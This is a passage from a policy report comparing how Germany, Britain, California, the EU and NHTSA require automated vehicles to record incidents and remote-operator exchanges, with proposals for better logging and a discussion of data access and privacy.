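| Driver's input reduced or suppressed | Yes | No | Nothing; the car was empty |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Yes | Yes | Nothing; no published account mentions one |
| Collision or EDR trigger | Yes | Yes | Nothing; the car hit nobody |
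| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Yes | Yes | At most the time of the stop, if the software classed it that way |
| Failure of the ADS or vehicle | Yes | Yes | Nothing; no published account mentions one |
| Lane change or crossing | Yes | Yes | Nothing without an emergency or collision soon afterwards |
| Request to the remote operator | No | Yes | The prompt's time, place and perhaps its reason |
| Input from the remote operator | No | Yes | The reply's time and place, but not necessarily the word "No" |
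| Software version, attached to each entry | Yes | Yes | Which software was running, though not the exchange itself |

Regulation 157 would preserve nothing useful about the agent. The EU regulation would preserve the order of events, which the NTSB's preliminary report leaves unclear, and roughly how long the agent took to answer. It requires the car to carry cameras that let a remote operator assess the situation, but it doesn't require the car to save the footage or the wording of either message.

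A company could also argue that the Austin agent wasn't a "remote intervention operator", because the EU definition lists tasks such as confirming a manoeuvre, requesting a stop and changing the itinerary, but not describing what a bus's lights are doing. A regulator would probably reject such a narrow reading, since the agent's answer released the car from its stop.

The images in UN Regulation 185 wouldn't help either, because they depend on a trigger. Passing a bus without touching anyone isn't a collision, and a time-to-collision trigger might not activate because the robotaxi's path ran beside the bus, not into it. China's recorder and SAE's logger have the same problem, since both concentrate their detail on triggered events. Even perfect images from the car might be sharper than the compressed picture that reached Michigan.

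German law comes closest. It requires storage of the connection's delay and bandwidth, and of information sent to the vehicle from outside, which would cover the reply. It wouldn't cover the prompt, which the vehicle sent out, and the statute doesn't mention the supervisor's screen.

None of these rules clearly requires a company to keep all three items. A short addition would fix this by requiring companies to treat every remote exchange as a trigger for recording, and to save the words of both messages, the choices on offer and the pictures as the agent saw them, with times from both clocks. Thirty seconds of video at 2 megabits a second takes 7.5 megabytes, so 1,000 exchanges would fit on an ordinary phone.

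### Germany: a supervisor who approves manoeuvres

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve only if that data is good enough and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger anyone.

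If the Austin exchange had happened in Germany, the car would have had to propose passing the bus and a supervisor would have had to approve it. Her responsibility would be much clearer than that of the agent in Michigan, who only answered a question about the scene. A company would also find it harder to describe her approval as only advice.

Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act makes the vehicle's keeper (the person or company that operates it) store 13 kinds of data. They include the vehicle's position and speed, the times when the driving function switched on and off, the number and times of approved manoeuvres, connection delay and bandwidth, and commands and information sent from outside. The keeper must store this data whenever:

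- the technical supervisor intervenes;
- the vehicle has an accident or a near miss;
- it swerves or changes lane unexpectedly;
- its operation suffers some other disturbance.

An intervention is therefore enough, even without a crash. The statute requires the keeper to count the manoeuvres that the supervisor approves but, oddly, not those she refuses. If she sends a refusal to the vehicle, it might still be recorded as information sent to the vehicle. If she doesn't answer, the record may not show whether she judged the manoeuvre unsafe or never saw the request.

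The federal motor transport authority can demand the data to check that vehicles operate safely, and people with a claim from an accident can ask the keeper for the data they need to pursue it. For Level 3 cars, which still have a driver, a separate section requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable for harm caused by its operation even without fault, so an injured person doesn't need to prove who made the mistake. Liability for deaths and injuries in an accident involving automated driving is capped at €10 million, twice the usual limit. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. The replay record matters more afterwards, when the insurer tries to recover what it paid from the manufacturer or a careless supervisor.

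### Britain: protection for the person in the driving seat

Before a self-driving vehicle can use the roads, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise it and a company to take responsibility for how it drives. This company is called the authorised self-driving entity. The government will judge vehicles against safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

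Some authorised vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person who is in position to take over but isn't driving. She can't be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the vehicle drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light. She remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. If the vehicle signals her to take over, her protection ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out.

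That makes the time of the handover decisive in a criminal case. Suppose a car gives its user ten seconds to take over and hits a cyclist at about the tenth second. The company is responsible for the driving at 9.5 seconds, but the user may be responsible at 10.5, so a timestamp accurate only to within a second can't show which of them was responsible. TRL, a British transport research company, treats the DSSAD as the evidence of who was responsible, and describes requirements for keeping the data, retrieving it securely and preventing tampering.

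A vehicle with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, which must oversee journeys and respond when something goes wrong. An agent like the one in Novi would work for that operator. If the vehicle passed a stopped bus illegally, the government could order changes, require the company to make amends or impose a fine. Hiding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, can be a crime. Under the Act, the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. If similar rules had applied to Cruise, its silence about the dragging could have been an offence.

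The Act also creates inspectors who, much like the NTSB, investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. They can enter premises and take evidence. Regulations and the conditions attached to authorisations and licences will set the detailed duties to record and share data, so it isn't clear from the Act alone whether a company must keep a recording of a remote agent's screen.

The government aimed to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already covers compensation. When a listed car causes harm while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then pursue the manufacturer.

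### California: 30 seconds before a collision

For over a decade, California has required automated cars to have a separate recorder. It must save the ADS's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision with a vehicle, object or person, in a form that nobody can edit, and the data must be kept for three years. Thirty seconds is six times what an ordinary EDR keeps, and in Santa Monica it would have covered the turn off Pearl Street.

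However, the statute requires a recording only when there is a collision, so an exchange like the one in Austin would not have to be recorded in California. Even after a crash, it covers what the car's sensors detected but not what a remote agent told the car.

The state regulates remote staff mostly through permits. A company that runs cars without drivers must keep a communication link with each car and train the people who use the link. The DMV's 2026 rules treat remote driving and remote assistance as different jobs, and require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The rules might have helped in San Francisco, where firefighters had to talk to a Cruise assistant through the car, but the assistant still wouldn't have known from the rules that a woman was underneath it.

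Since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice gives the DMV a reason to investigate and, if necessary, to restrict or suspend a permit, but unlike an ordinary ticket, it carries no fixed fine. It also creates an outside record of an incident with no crash, which neither the EDR nor the 30-second recorder would do, but only if an officer sees the incident.

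California's vehicle code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is there, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". This definition has become unclear for robotaxis, where the operator might be an employee at the depot, a dispatcher or the company. Civil courts instead rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, so an injured person usually has to prove that somebody was careless or that the product was defective. They therefore need the record sooner than they would in Germany or Britain.

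| | Germany | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays an injured person first? | The keeper, through its insurer | The car's insurer | Whoever a court finds liable, or settles |
| Who answers for the driving? | Depends on the keeper's, supervisor's and manufacturer's duties | The authorised company while the car drives itself | The company, through permits and police notices |
| What must the record contain? | 13 kinds of data, including outside commands | Mostly left to regulations and licences | Sensor data for 30 seconds |
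| Does a remote intervention trigger it? | Yes | Not under the Act itself | No, only a collision does |
| Can a victim get the data? | Yes, by asking the keeper | Mostly through the courts | Mostly through the courts |

Germany has the best of the three recording rules for remote assistance. Britain's rules on who is responsible for the driving are clearer, but most of them aren't in force yet.

### The federal Standing General Order

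The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes to NHTSA but doesn't specify what they must record. As amended in June 2025, it gives a company five days to report a serious crash, such as one in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or an airbag deploys. Companies must report minor crashes involving an ADS monthly if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. The order covers a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

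The order has been valuable. It revealed Tesla's remote-driving crashes and the crash in Clute, neither of which the public would otherwise have known much about. But it has several limits:

- It covers crashes, so Waymo's school-bus passings weren't reportable under it, however dangerous they were.
- A company reports only what it learns about. One whose cars send data home will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain.
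- Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within its approved conditions. Those happen to be three of the most useful fields.
- Reports contain no count of miles, takeovers or remote exchanges.
- The log stays with the company unless NHTSA requests it.
- The order doesn't decide who was responsible.

### Who should see the data?

Investigators want as much data as possible because the key evidence in many of this report's incidents was something a basic recorder wouldn't have saved, such as a changing object label in Tempe or an agent's reply in Austin. Insurers need the data because laws like Britain's make them pay first and recover the money later. Victims need it most but usually have the least access, since they don't own the car and have no contract with its maker.

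Companies reply that a full log reveals how their software works. That is true of the code and many intermediate calculations, and a rival could learn something from thousands of planned paths. The argument is much less convincing for a pedal reading, a timestamp or the word "No". Tesla claimed that whole crash narratives were trade secrets until May 2026, and publishing them does not seem to have done the company serious harm.

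Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let the user of a connected product, such as a car, obtain the data it generates and pass it to somebody else, such as an insurer. A company can withhold trade secrets if it shows that disclosing them is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. Only the user has this right to the data, so it doesn't help a pedestrian hit by the car.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Tesla said for years after the Key Largo crash that it had no crash file. A company that did the same in a European court would risk losing much of its case through this presumption.

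Privacy is in some respects a better objection than trade secrets, because the people affected didn't choose to take part. A robotaxi films thousands of passers-by a day, and its location history shows where passengers live, worship and see a doctor. UN guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make the history of when the ADS switched on and off available on the car's own display, but restrict access to the exact times. Restricting them seems backwards for a crash, where the exact times matter most, though an investigator with legal authority could still obtain them.

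The argument over image resolution is harder to settle, because the detail that helps investigators reconstruct an incident can also identify passers-by. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 100-degree view records about 19 pixels per degree. At that resolution, a school bus's stop sign 45 centimetres wide and 30 metres away is about 16 pixels wide in the image. A passer-by's face 15 centimetres wide and 5 metres away is about 33 pixels wide, which may be enough to recognise the person. If the image is reduced to 480 pixels across, the face shrinks to 8 pixels and the sign to 4, which makes both unrecognisable.

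Frame rate also matters, because a recorder that saves one picture a second could miss a bus's flashing lights. Storing sharp, frequent images for a short period and limiting who can open them looks like a better compromise than storing poor images that anybody may see. Software can blur faces before a wider release, but it can't restore a stop sign the recorder never captured clearly. Manufacturers would have to pay for more memory that can survive a crash, but the cost is modest next to the price of a robotaxi's sensors.

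A proposal from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, starts from what the public would want explained. Its focus group on AI in driving described a girl called Molly, whom a driverless car hits while she is crossing the road alone. The car is empty and nobody sees the crash. The group then set out questions that the car's data should answer:

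- Did the software know that it had hit somebody, and when and where?
- When did it detect Molly, and when did it recognise that she was a human?
- When did it detect the risk of a collision?
- What did it do to avoid or soften the collision, and when?

Uber's log contains answers to nearly all of the ITU's questions about Elaine Herzberg's death, including that the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. A DSSAD that met Regulation 157 would record hardly any of those answers, because the regulation's list of required events doesn't include detecting a person. Recording the answers would greatly improve the record of a crash like Tempe or Santa Monica, but a reviewer of the Austin exchange would also need to know what a human told the car and what she was looking at when she said it.
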